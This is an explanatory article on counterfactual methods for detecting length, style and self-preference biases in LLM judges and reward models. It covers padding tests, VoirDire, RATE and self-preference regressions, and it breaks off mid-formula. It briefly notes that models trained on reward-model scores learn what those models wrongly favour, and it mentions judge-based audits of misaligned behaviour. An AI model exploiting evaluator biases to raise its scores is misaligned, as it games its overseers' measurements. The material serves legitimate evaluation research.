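# Counterfactual tests for self-preference, style bias and unnamed bias in AI evaluators

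## What is a counterfactual test of an AI evaluator?

A counterfactual test of an AI evaluator is an experiment on a system that grades text. The tester takes an answer the system has graded, edits something that shouldn't affect the grade, and has the system grade it again. If the grade changes, and would not have changed without the edit, the edit caused the difference. The idea comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened if one thing had been different.

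### Evaluators and their verdicts

An evaluator here is any AI system that scores or ranks answers, usually an LLM judge or a reward model. An LLM judge is a large language model, like the ones behind chatbots, prompted to score an answer or choose between two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and found that GPT-4's choices agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and 46% of those from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 43% used human evaluation and only 16% checked the judge against people.

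A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train other models, which learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly favours. Developers train the reward model on preference data, meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or another AI preferred one. The usual method, described in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind, a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on human preference pairs, whose score serves as a proxy for quality.

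*JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a judge's criteria are in its prompt, while a reward model's are implicit in its training data. A tester therefore has no written instructions on what a reward model should ignore. LLM judges can also take a reward model's place in training, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained other models on the judges' verdicts.

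Safety assessments use AI judges too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in misaligned behaviour relative to Claude Opus 5, based on an "automated behavioral audit". *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes one model that probes the target in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model that scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions. If that judge favoured a particular writing style, the comparison between models would have the same bias.

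Verdicts come as scores or as pairwise choices. Scoring requires fewer judgments, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences. The two forms can also give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers many times. The average scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept picking winners. A bias too small to show up in a ten-point score could therefore still decide a forced choice between two close answers.

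### Bias relative to a criterion

Here, an evaluator is biased when its verdict depends on something irrelevant to the criterion it is supposed to apply. The same feature can be irrelevant to one criterion and relevant to another. If two replies to a customer both give the correct refund date, but one is curt and the other courteous, an evaluator grading accuracy should score them equally. An evaluator grading politeness should score the courteous reply higher.

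In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an evaluator as a function J(x, c) of an item x and a criterion c. They call an edit quality-preserving if the correct verdict under c stays the same, and quality-changing if it doesn't. Putting a scientific claim into a different register is quality-preserving if the criterion is whether the claim fits its evidence, but quality-changing if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine which kind it is. Changing "in some basins" to "in all basins" can change the correct verdict on a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. A good evaluator should give the same verdict after quality-preserving edits and, as a separate requirement, respond to quality-changing ones.

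Some accusations of bias are hard to settle. If the prompt only asks which answer is "better", a preference for longer answers might be a bias, or it might reflect that many readers want detail. Someone has to decide which it is, because an experiment can only measure how much the evaluator's choices depend on length.

### Potential outcomes and confounders

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate a length bias, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways. They may come from stronger models or contain more facts. A variable that varies with both the attribute being tested and the score is called a confounder, and it distorts the comparison.

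*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes testing a reward model's response to sentiment on data where the very negative answers also happen to have more typos. To illustrate with invented numbers, if half of the negative answers and a tenth of the positive ones contain typos, and the reward model deducts two points for typos and ignores sentiment, the positive answers will still average 0.8 points higher. Confounding can just as easily hide a real effect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) correlated verdicts with differences in length for 21 judges and found values below 0.011 for all of them. But those correlations would understate a preference for longer answers if the longer answers in the data tended to be worse in some other respect.

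Causal inference handles this with *potential outcomes*. It considers two versions of each answer, called a counterfactual pair, which are identical except that one has the attribute and the other lacks it. The attribute's effect on that answer's score is the difference between the scores the two versions would get. In medicine, nobody sees both outcomes, because a patient either took the drug or didn't. With text, someone can write the missing version, though rewrites are rarely perfect.

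Averaging the difference over many answers gives the average treatment effect, which Reber and colleagues write as

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where X is the prompt, Y(1) and Y(0) are the answer with and without the attribute, R is the reward model's score and E means the average. It is in the same units as the score, so an effect of 0.4 means that switching the attribute on raises the score by 0.4 points on average. The figure belongs to a particular set of answers. Reber and colleagues note that the effect among answers that already have the attribute can differ substantially from the effect among answers that lack it, so a padding test on terse answers need not predict what happens to long ones.

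### Counterfactual invariance

An evaluator can be very biased even if the average treatment effect is zero. If bold type raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average effect is zero, but every score is wrong. A stricter requirement is that no verdict should change.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave that requirement its formal statement. They were not writing about judges of AI. Their subject was text classifiers, such as programs that read a restaurant review and predict whether it is favourable, and the informal "stress tests" that practitioners had begun to run on them: change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and see whether the prediction moves. Let Z stand for whatever should not influence the prediction (here, the cuisine), and let X(z) be the text as it would have been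 had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. Write f for the classifier. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that its prediction is the same for every such version of the text:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

whichever two values z and z′ one picks, apart from cases of probability zero. To apply this to an evaluator, read f as the judge or reward model and Z as length, tone or the name of the author.

The condition is demanding and not always desirable. Suppose that enthusiastic reviewers write in more detail, and that the detail makes their reviews more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm then has to ignore the detail too, and Veitch and colleagues accept that this loses useful information. They leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in a given application. The definition also assumes that f always gives the same output for the same input. Many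 LLM judges don't, so for them the condition should be that the probability of each verdict stays the same.

### A worked example

Padding tests date from the earliest studies of LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, preferred it 8.7% of the time.

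Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, must choose A or B in each, and picks A in 100. The tester then pads answer A in every pair with words that add nothing and runs the judge again. Thirty verdicts move from B to A and ten move from A to B, so A now wins 120. The net shift is 20 verdicts in 200, or 10 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction, is 40 in 200, or 20%. The net shift corresponds to an average treatment effect on A's chance of winning, and the flip rate measures departures from invariance.

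A judge may change its ruling even when the input stays the same. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge ruled twice on 82 unedited items and changed its ruling on 11 of them (13%). Rulings can still change at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran identical inputs ten times through each of four judges at that setting and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Yagubyan, at a temperature of one, found that an average of 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict, but the order of the answers varied between runs and may explain some of those departures. That figure also isn't directly comparable with the rate at which two single runs disagree. If 10% of runs depart from the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two single runs disagree 18% of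 the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

So the tester needs a third run, under the same conditions, with nothing edited. Say it comes out like this:

| Compared with the first run | Moved to A | Moved to B | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A padded | 30 | 10 | 20% | +10 points |
| Nothing edited | 13 | 13 | 13% | 0 |

Most of the 20% now looks like noise, but the lean towards A does not. A sign test measures how unlikely that lean would be by chance. The test ignores the 160 verdicts that didn't change. If padding made no difference, the original and padded runs would be interchangeable, so each of the 40 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 30 or more heads in 40 fair coin tosses is about 0.0011, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.002. Yagubyan applied a sign test to position and found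 that one of the two judges gave most of its verdicts to the answer presented first on 21 of the 29 questions (p = 0.024).

An unedited rerun is useful even with a sign test. Symmetrical noise can't make the changed verdicts lean towards A, but two other things can. The company serving the model might have updated it between the runs, in which case the verdicts could drift towards A regardless of the padding. Or the tester might have padded only the answers that lost the first time, so that any changed verdict must go to A. In either case, an unedited rerun of the same pairs would also lean towards A, which would reveal the problem. The rerun also catches a bias that the sign test misses. If 20 verdicts had moved each way after padding, the net shift would be zero, but a flip rate of 20% against a noise rate of, say, 3% would mean that padding was helping some answers and hurting others.

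A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs but still strongly preferred one position. A result also doesn't automatically apply to the same model in another setting. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the whole configuration, including the prompt template, the grading instructions and the software that extracts the verdict, and treats a change in any component as a new judge.

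### Three degrees of foreknowledge

In the padding test, the tester already suspected that the evaluator was biased by length. Tests differ in how much the tester has to suspect beforehand, and it helps to distinguish three degrees.

**The tester names an attribute** and edits it. For example, the tester might pad an answer or, as in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), add a fake citation to the worse of two answers, which should still lose. Veitch and colleagues' definition belongs here, because checking invariance to Z requires saying what Z is. This kind of test can measure how much the named attribute affects the evaluator, but it can't detect the effects of other attributes.

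**The tester names only a type of edit or comparison**, such as rewording every answer, without specifying which property of the wording might matter. Usami and colleagues showed judges two exact copies of the same answer, so any preference was an error whatever its cause. Four combinations of judge and criterion produced no preference in 102 trials each, and a further judge produced two in 102. Because the tester doesn't name a cause, a failure doesn't reveal one. A biased judge can also pass, since one that favors long answers will call two copies of a long answer a tie.

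**No bias is named in advance.** The tester has only prompts, answers and verdicts, and has to find out from them what the evaluator responds to. An unnamed bias is one found this way, which no one had described or set out to test before the audit. The tester can't write the edited copies in advance without knowing what to edit. A search through existing verdicts may suggest a candidate, but only as a correlation, which confounders could explain just as they could in the comparison of long and short answers. Testing the candidate requires editing it in or out and having the answers graded again.

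## Why are edited copies needed, and how are their flaws corrected?

Editing answers and grading them again at least doubles the work of an evaluation, so it would be easier to find an evaluator's biases in the scores it has already given. A popular approach is to combine the scores of several LLM judges, which tends to cancel the errors they make independently but not the ones they share. If every judge favors long answers, their scores for long answers will agree, and that agreement will look like evidence of quality.

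### What scores alone can't reveal

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, proved that even an unlimited supply of scores can't settle whether judges agree because of quality or because of something else. They write the scores that a panel gives to one answer as

x = uq + vc

where x lists one score per judge, q is the answer's quality and c is a nuisance such as length. The lists u and v hold each judge's sensitivity to quality and to the nuisance. In the theorem, q and c are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, while u and v are perpendicular and have length one. Rotate u and v together by any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, rotate q and c to match, and the formula produces exactly the same scores with a different direction labelled as quality. Nothing in the scores favours one labelling over another, because a pair of independent standard bell-curve variables has the same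 distribution after any rotation.

The problem arises even with two judges. In this example, judge 1's score is 3q + c and judge 2's is 3q − c, each measured from that judge's own average. (These sensitivities don't have length one, but the argument doesn't need them to.) Under this explanation, A, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8 because both judges respond strongly to quality. Explanations B and C in the table below predict the same spread of scores and the same correlation, so no quantity of scores could rule them out. The fourth column shows what each explanation implies about an answer that got 7 from judge 1 and 5 from judge 2.

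| Explanation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | An answer scored 7 and 5 | Its scores if padding raises c by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both judges mainly reward quality | 3q + c | 3q − c | q = 2, c = 1 | 8 and 4 |
| B: both judges mainly reward length | q + 3c | −q + 3c | q = 1, c = 2 | 10 and 8 |
| C: both reward quality and penalise length | 3q − c | 1.8q − 2.6c | q = 2.2, c = −0.4 | 6 and 2.4 |

B is A with the names of the two causes swapped, and C is A after a rotation of about 37 degrees. With distributions other than the bell curve, some rotations would be detectable in the scores, but the swap still would not be, because it changes only the names.

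The theorem applies when only the scores are available. Human grades for some of the answers would show which direction corresponds to quality. Word counts would also help in this model, where length and quality are unrelated, but they would help less in real data, where the two are often confounded.

### How edits separate quality from the nuisance

An edit that changes c but not q makes it possible to distinguish A, B and C. Quality contributes the same amount to the score before and after the edit, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only v times the change in c, plus noise. In the last column of the table, padding moves the two judges' scores in opposite directions under A, raises both by 3 under B and lowers both under C. Without noise, one padded copy would be enough to tell the three apart.

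Shin and Sala built a method on this, named after *voir dire*, the questioning of prospective jurors before a trial. For each pair of original and edited answers, they compute the list Δ of changes in the judges' scores. They then average the products of those changes into a matrix, Ḡ = mean of ΔΔᵀ, whose main directions are those in which the edits shift the judges' scores. They don't subtract the average change first, because a uniform rise in scores after padding is itself a bias.

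The next step shrinks the part of every answer's scores that lies in those directions:

x̃ = x − α Ḡx / λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Ḡ (its strength in the direction of greatest change) and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. Suppose explanation B is the true one. Padding moves both judges by 3, so every entry of Ḡ is 9 and λ is 18. With α at 1, the scores 7 and 5 become 1 and −1, which is exactly what quality contributed under B.

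The last step chooses a weight for each judge, by maximising

variance of wᵀx̃ across answers / (wᵀḠw + ρ‖w‖²)

so that the combined score still distinguishes between answers but hardly moves when someone edits the nuisance. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two aims.

Paired edits identify the nuisance direction, but they don't show which end of the remaining direction represents higher quality. Under B, the cleaned scores are 1 and −1, and the padded copies don't show whether judge 1 or judge 2 rewards quality. Shin and Sala choose the sign that makes the sum of the weights positive, which assumes that the panel rewards quality on balance. Under B, the two weights add up to zero, so this rule can't determine the sign.

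Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models, and compared it with ways of combining judges that use only the unedited scores. It beat the best of them on 11 datasets. On the six datasets with numerical scores, error fell by an average of 7.4%. Yelp reviews raised that average, with a reduction of 26.8%, from 0.694 stars to 0.508. The other five reductions were between 2.5% and 4.8%. On the six datasets with two possible verdicts, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on average and by 5.3 at most. The exception was CivilComments, where the judges had to spot toxic comments. VoirDire scored 73.9% on it, against 74.7% for CARE-SVD, which infers shared nuisances from the scores alone.

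These gains also depend on how the edits were chosen. For each dataset, Shin and Sala started with 12 to 53 candidate types of edit and kept the two to six that worked best on a validation set with correct labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having so many options to choose from.

A narrower experiment used no quality labels. Shin and Sala took existing rewrites that add either emojis and rich formatting or fake references, and measured how far each method's combined score moved. VoirDire's moved 27.3% less than CARE-SVD's for formatting and 18.2% less for references. They also calibrated VoirDire on related edits, such as numbered lists or topic icons, and tested it on the original rewrites. Calibration on the three formatting variants kept 72% to 81% of the benefit for formatting and, more surprisingly, 91% to 103% for fake references. Calibrating on one kind of edit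 can apparently correct for a nuisance that the edit doesn't include, provided that both push the panel's scores in the same direction.

### Equal pass rates don't imply invariance

Another way to avoid editing is to check whether verdicts are statistically independent of an attribute, such as whether warm and cool answers pass equally often after adjustment for any confounders. Equal pass rates would not prove that tone has no effect on verdicts. Counterfactual invariance implies this kind of independence, but Fawkes and Evans (2023) showed in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that independence does not imply counterfactual invariance.

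One of their counterexamples also works for a judge that passes or fails answers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each answer is warm or cool. The judge passes half of the answers only if they are warm and the other half only if they are cool. Half of the warm answers and half of the cool ones pass, so tone and verdict are independent. Yet changing the tone of any answer would reverse its verdict.

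Fawkes and Evans also showed that if a judge fails the same share p of answers in each group, the share of verdicts that tone leaves unaffected can be anything from |1 − 2p| to 1. At a failure rate of 50%, the range runs from none of the verdicts to all of them. At a failure rate of 10%, at least 80% are unaffected, but only because so few answers fail in either group. Among the causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, meaning that a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. Edited copies would expose the judge in the example, because its flip rate would be 100% even though the average effect of tone is zero.

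### Why a rewriter also fixes the typos

These tests assume that the edit changes only the feature being tested. Swapping the order of two answers or putting a marker in front of every line comes close, because the words stay the same. But changing a text's length or tone requires rewriting it, and testers usually use a language model to do this.

Shin and Sala rejected rewrites that changed a number, added or removed a negation, added a web address or replaced too many of the original words. One shortened Yelp review passed these checks but weakened the reviewer's praise. In the original, the reviewer loved the patio and liked the place "a lot better" since it moved. In the shortened version, the patio is nice and the reviewer likes the place "more". The judges had to guess the reviewer's star rating, so an edit meant to leave the correct rating unchanged may have lowered it. Shin and Sala's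 analysis shows that extra pairs reduce random error but can't remove a systematic error of this kind.

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, accepts that rewrites have flaws and tries to make them cancel. They demonstrate it on an attribute that no sensible reward model should care about: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did start with a vowel, so that typos became a confounder, and asked GPT-4o to change the opening of each review. GPT-4o corrected the typos as well, without being asked to. One review fared like this:

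| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The naive estimator is the plain comparison of group averages, in which the typos count against the vowel.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite. For this review the difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the same review with and without an opening vowel removes the differences between reviews, but it introduces another difference, because GPT-4o has rewritten only one of the two versions.

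RATE has GPT-4o rewrite its first rewrite to restore the original attribute, then compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos. Here both receive a reward of −5.6, so the difference is 0. The original review is used only to produce the rewrites, and its reward does not enter the estimate.

The same thing happens with changes that are harder to foresee than typo correction. Another review began with "My girlfriend", which GPT-4o changed to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the review would start with a vowel. The second rewrite, which reversed the vowel change, began with "My ex-girlfriend". Both versions that RATE compares therefore contain the added "ex", and their rewards were −5.2 and −5.1.

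For answers that start with the attribute, RATE averages the reward of the second rewrite minus that of the first. For answers that start without it, RATE subtracts the second from the first, so that it always subtracts the reward of the version without the attribute. Weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each group gives the average treatment effect.

### When the errors don't cancel

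Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one for whatever the rewriter changes by accident. Under both assumptions, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

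(effect of the attribute) + (average reward from accidental changes) − (average reward from accidental changes)

and the last two terms cancel.

The first assumption fails, for example, if the rewriter adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive and removes them whenever it makes a text negative. Only the positive versions then have exclamation marks, however many times the text is rewritten. If a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts a point for exclamation marks, RATE reports an effect of −1 for positive sentiment, although the true effect is zero.

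Something similar may have happened in Reber and colleagues' printed examples. One text lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to prepare a student for. GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree is "unable" to do so, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When positive sentiment was restored, the reward rose to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole difference to sentiment, but part of it could be a penalty for a claim that had become false. Other texts had no sentiment to change. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten to ask whether they should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by eye and advise using only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

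The second assumption fails if the accidental changes alter how much the attribute affects the score. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points for a positive tone, but only to texts without typos, and every answer in the dataset has typos. Making these answers positive would not raise their scores, so the true effect on this dataset is zero. But the rewriter removes the typos in both directions, as the first assumption allows, and RATE estimates an effect of two points. That estimate is correct for text without typos, and may be more useful than the true effect on the dataset if the reward model will mostly grade the output of other language models, which rarely misspell words.

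A less obvious problem is that RATE compares two versions that have been through the rewriter a different number of times, while its proof assumes that the accidental changes in both come from the same distribution. If each pass adds polish that raises the score by another half point, RATE overstates the effect by half a point for answers that began with the attribute and understates it by half a point for those that began without it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size.

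### What RATE found

In the experiment with vowels and typos, Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words step by step. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. This is about the most favourable test possible for RATE, because the rewriter almost always fixes typos when rewriting in either direction.

The second experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which predicts whether a film review is positive. A review's length should have little effect on that prediction, so the correct estimate is again close to zero. Reber and colleagues selected more than 9,000 reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The naive estimate changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near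 zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's didn't. In a third experiment, on how much helpfulness affects a reward model's score, making helpful answers more complex raised the naive estimate but left both rewriting estimates nearly constant. Rewriting once removed most of the confounding in two of the three experiments, and the second rewrite made a large difference only where the rewriter was changing something that affected the reward model's score.

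Reber and colleagues then tested leading reward models on ordinary data. The effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller under RATE than under the naive comparison, and the effect of sentiment was larger. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT had built one of the models to correct several biases in another, including a bias towards length. Under RATE, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity instead.

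Reber and colleagues printed the scores of eight randomly chosen examples from this dataset. One was a forum answer about the history of shooter games, typed mostly in lower case, with a reward of 0.117. When GPT-4o made it longer, the reward rose to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, the reward fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain did not come from length. Across all eight examples, the average length effect is 0.019 with the single-rewrite method and 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they illustrate how much of an apparent preference for length can be a preference for tidy prose.

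This doesn't show that reward models are free of length bias. RATE's prompts don't specify how much "longer" or "shorter" a rewrite should be. If the second rewrite only partly undoes the first, the versions RATE compares will be closer in length than the originals were. Two of the three judges in Zheng and colleagues' padding test favoured padding. "Longer" can mean more repetition or more detail, and an evaluator may respond differently to each.

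### Other ways to deal with flawed rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to build pairs for five attributes, including length and jargon. They also asked people which answer in each pair was better, collecting three judgments on each of 100 pairs per attribute. These judgments are useful because double rewriting can't remove a change that always accompanies the attribute. In one example, the short answer states that regular exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. An evaluator that prefers the long answer might be responding to the extra words or the extra information, and a second rewrite that shortens the answer would probably delete both. With human preferences for the same pairs, a tester can at least see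 whether the evaluator favours the long version more often than people do.

People can also check directly whether an edit preserved quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) had two annotators judge whether each sampled rewrite contained the intended superficial feature, and whether the originally preferred answer would still be preferable with that feature set aside. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the sample is small, whereas an equivalence test succeeds only if the data show that any difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. Three annotators rated answers carrying markers such as a claim of authority or of majority support, and their average ratings stayed within 0.30 points of the neutral value, 3, on every dimension. A claim that experts agree is a kind of evidence,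 so a judge that gave it some weight might be reasoning sensibly, but the human raters gave it almost none.

Human checks are expensive, so other projects have models do the filtering. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model may declare an edit infeasible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus gets one chance to correct a failure, and any rewrite that fails again is discarded. Double rewriting keeps every answer and relies on the errors cancelling on average, whereas filtering is meant to make each pair valid. However, the pairs that survive filtering may not be typical. If angry answers are hard to rewrite cleanly, for example, few of them will remain and the test will reveal little about them.

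Smaller edits are less likely to introduce errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether an attribute applies to the answer, which would rule out edits that describe clothes as "frustratingly square", and then locates the passage to change. It compared this procedure with direct rewriting and with random edits on 50 pairs of answers. Two models graded the edits, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written them, so its grades may reflect self-preference.

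Some studies use rewrites without correcting their errors. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and trains a reward model on single rewrites that approximate them. Automated searches for new biases, such as the one in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), are subject to the same errors wherever they rely on rewrites.

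Even a flawless edit can mislead, because language models are sensitive to wording and almost any change to a text will alter some outputs. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they were testing changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias. Rerunning the original questions would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording, because a rerun changes no words.

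Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they reanalysed a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With the same comparison, they still found a clear effect in the expected direction on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, where earlier work had documented gender bias.

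They tested models answering questions, but the control also works for evaluators. A tester would pad one copy of an answer, paraphrase another to a similar extent, and check whether the padding changes the verdict more than the paraphrase does. Flip rates ignore direction, so for edits that have a natural direction, Yang and colleagues add a regression that estimates which way the outputs move and by how much.

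## Do judges favour their own answers once quality is held fixed?

A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be right, since people tend to choose strong models as judges and strong models write better answers. Quality is therefore a confounder, and only a preference that remains after accounting for it counts as self-preference. A tester can test for other biases by padding an answer or changing its tone, but as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites*, perturbing an answer can't introduce self-preference in the same way. Changing the author's name only measures the response to a name. Researchers have instead compared the judge's answers with other models' answers of matching quality, and the results depend heavily on what they count as a match.

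### Win rates and gold judgments

The earliest studies did little to control for quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) compared the scores a judge gave its own summaries with those it gave other models' summaries, so a judge that wrote the best summaries would look biased. Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared the win rates assigned by judges with those assigned by people. This partly accounts for quality, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that a judge may differ from people in ways unrelated to authorship, for example by being more lenient with everyone.

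*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a win rate can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, compared its own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and gave itself 52.3% of the wins. A panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgements with Llama's alone would suggest a slight bias towards itself, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0%.

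They turned this comparison into a measure, the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge). It assumes that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, then

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

where σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score difference into a probability. In practice, the DBG score is the judge's win rate according to itself minus its win rate according to the "gold" panel, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased.

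The panel is an imperfect measure of quality. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 comparisons between two Llama models, compared with the 54% expected by chance given the same win rates. A more serious problem is that the DBG formula doesn't distinguish incompetence from self-preference. A judge that picks winners at random, with no preference for its own answers, still gives itself half the wins. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points.

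### Checkable answers and statistical adjustment

Tasks with checkable answers do not need a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). They then looked at the comparisons where exactly one answer was correct.

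Strong judges were usually right when they chose their own answers. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, and on MMLU 73% of the time. The 97% and 86% figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks it in 90 of those 95 and in four of the other five. Then about 96% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it picks its own answer in 80% of the comparisons where that answer is wrong.

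Those defended errors may come from the model repeating its mistake when it judges, rather than from self-preference. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will answer 54, and as a judge it will also prefer 54 to 56, whoever wrote the answers.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took a statistical route. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on up to six dimensions such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then rated the answers. A regression predicts each judge's rating from the human one:

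judge's rating = baseline + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is from the same model family)

The baseline adjusts for the judge's leniency and for the dimension being rated. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other. This method handles a judge that rates at random better than the DBG score does, because β and γ both come out at about zero.

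GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too high (a positive γ), Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, around 0.02 when average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families.

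Noise in the human ratings weakens the adjustment. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When ratings measure quality imprecisely, the regression removes only part of the real difference between models, and some of the rest ends up in γ. A judge whose answers are better than their ratings will then look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar estimates when they replaced the human ratings with those of models from a separate family. Their regression still gives each judge a single β for all questions, so it can't allow for a judge that is worse at judging the questions it has misunderstood.

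### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They start by splitting the gap between a judge's win rate according to itself and the win rate it deserves:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

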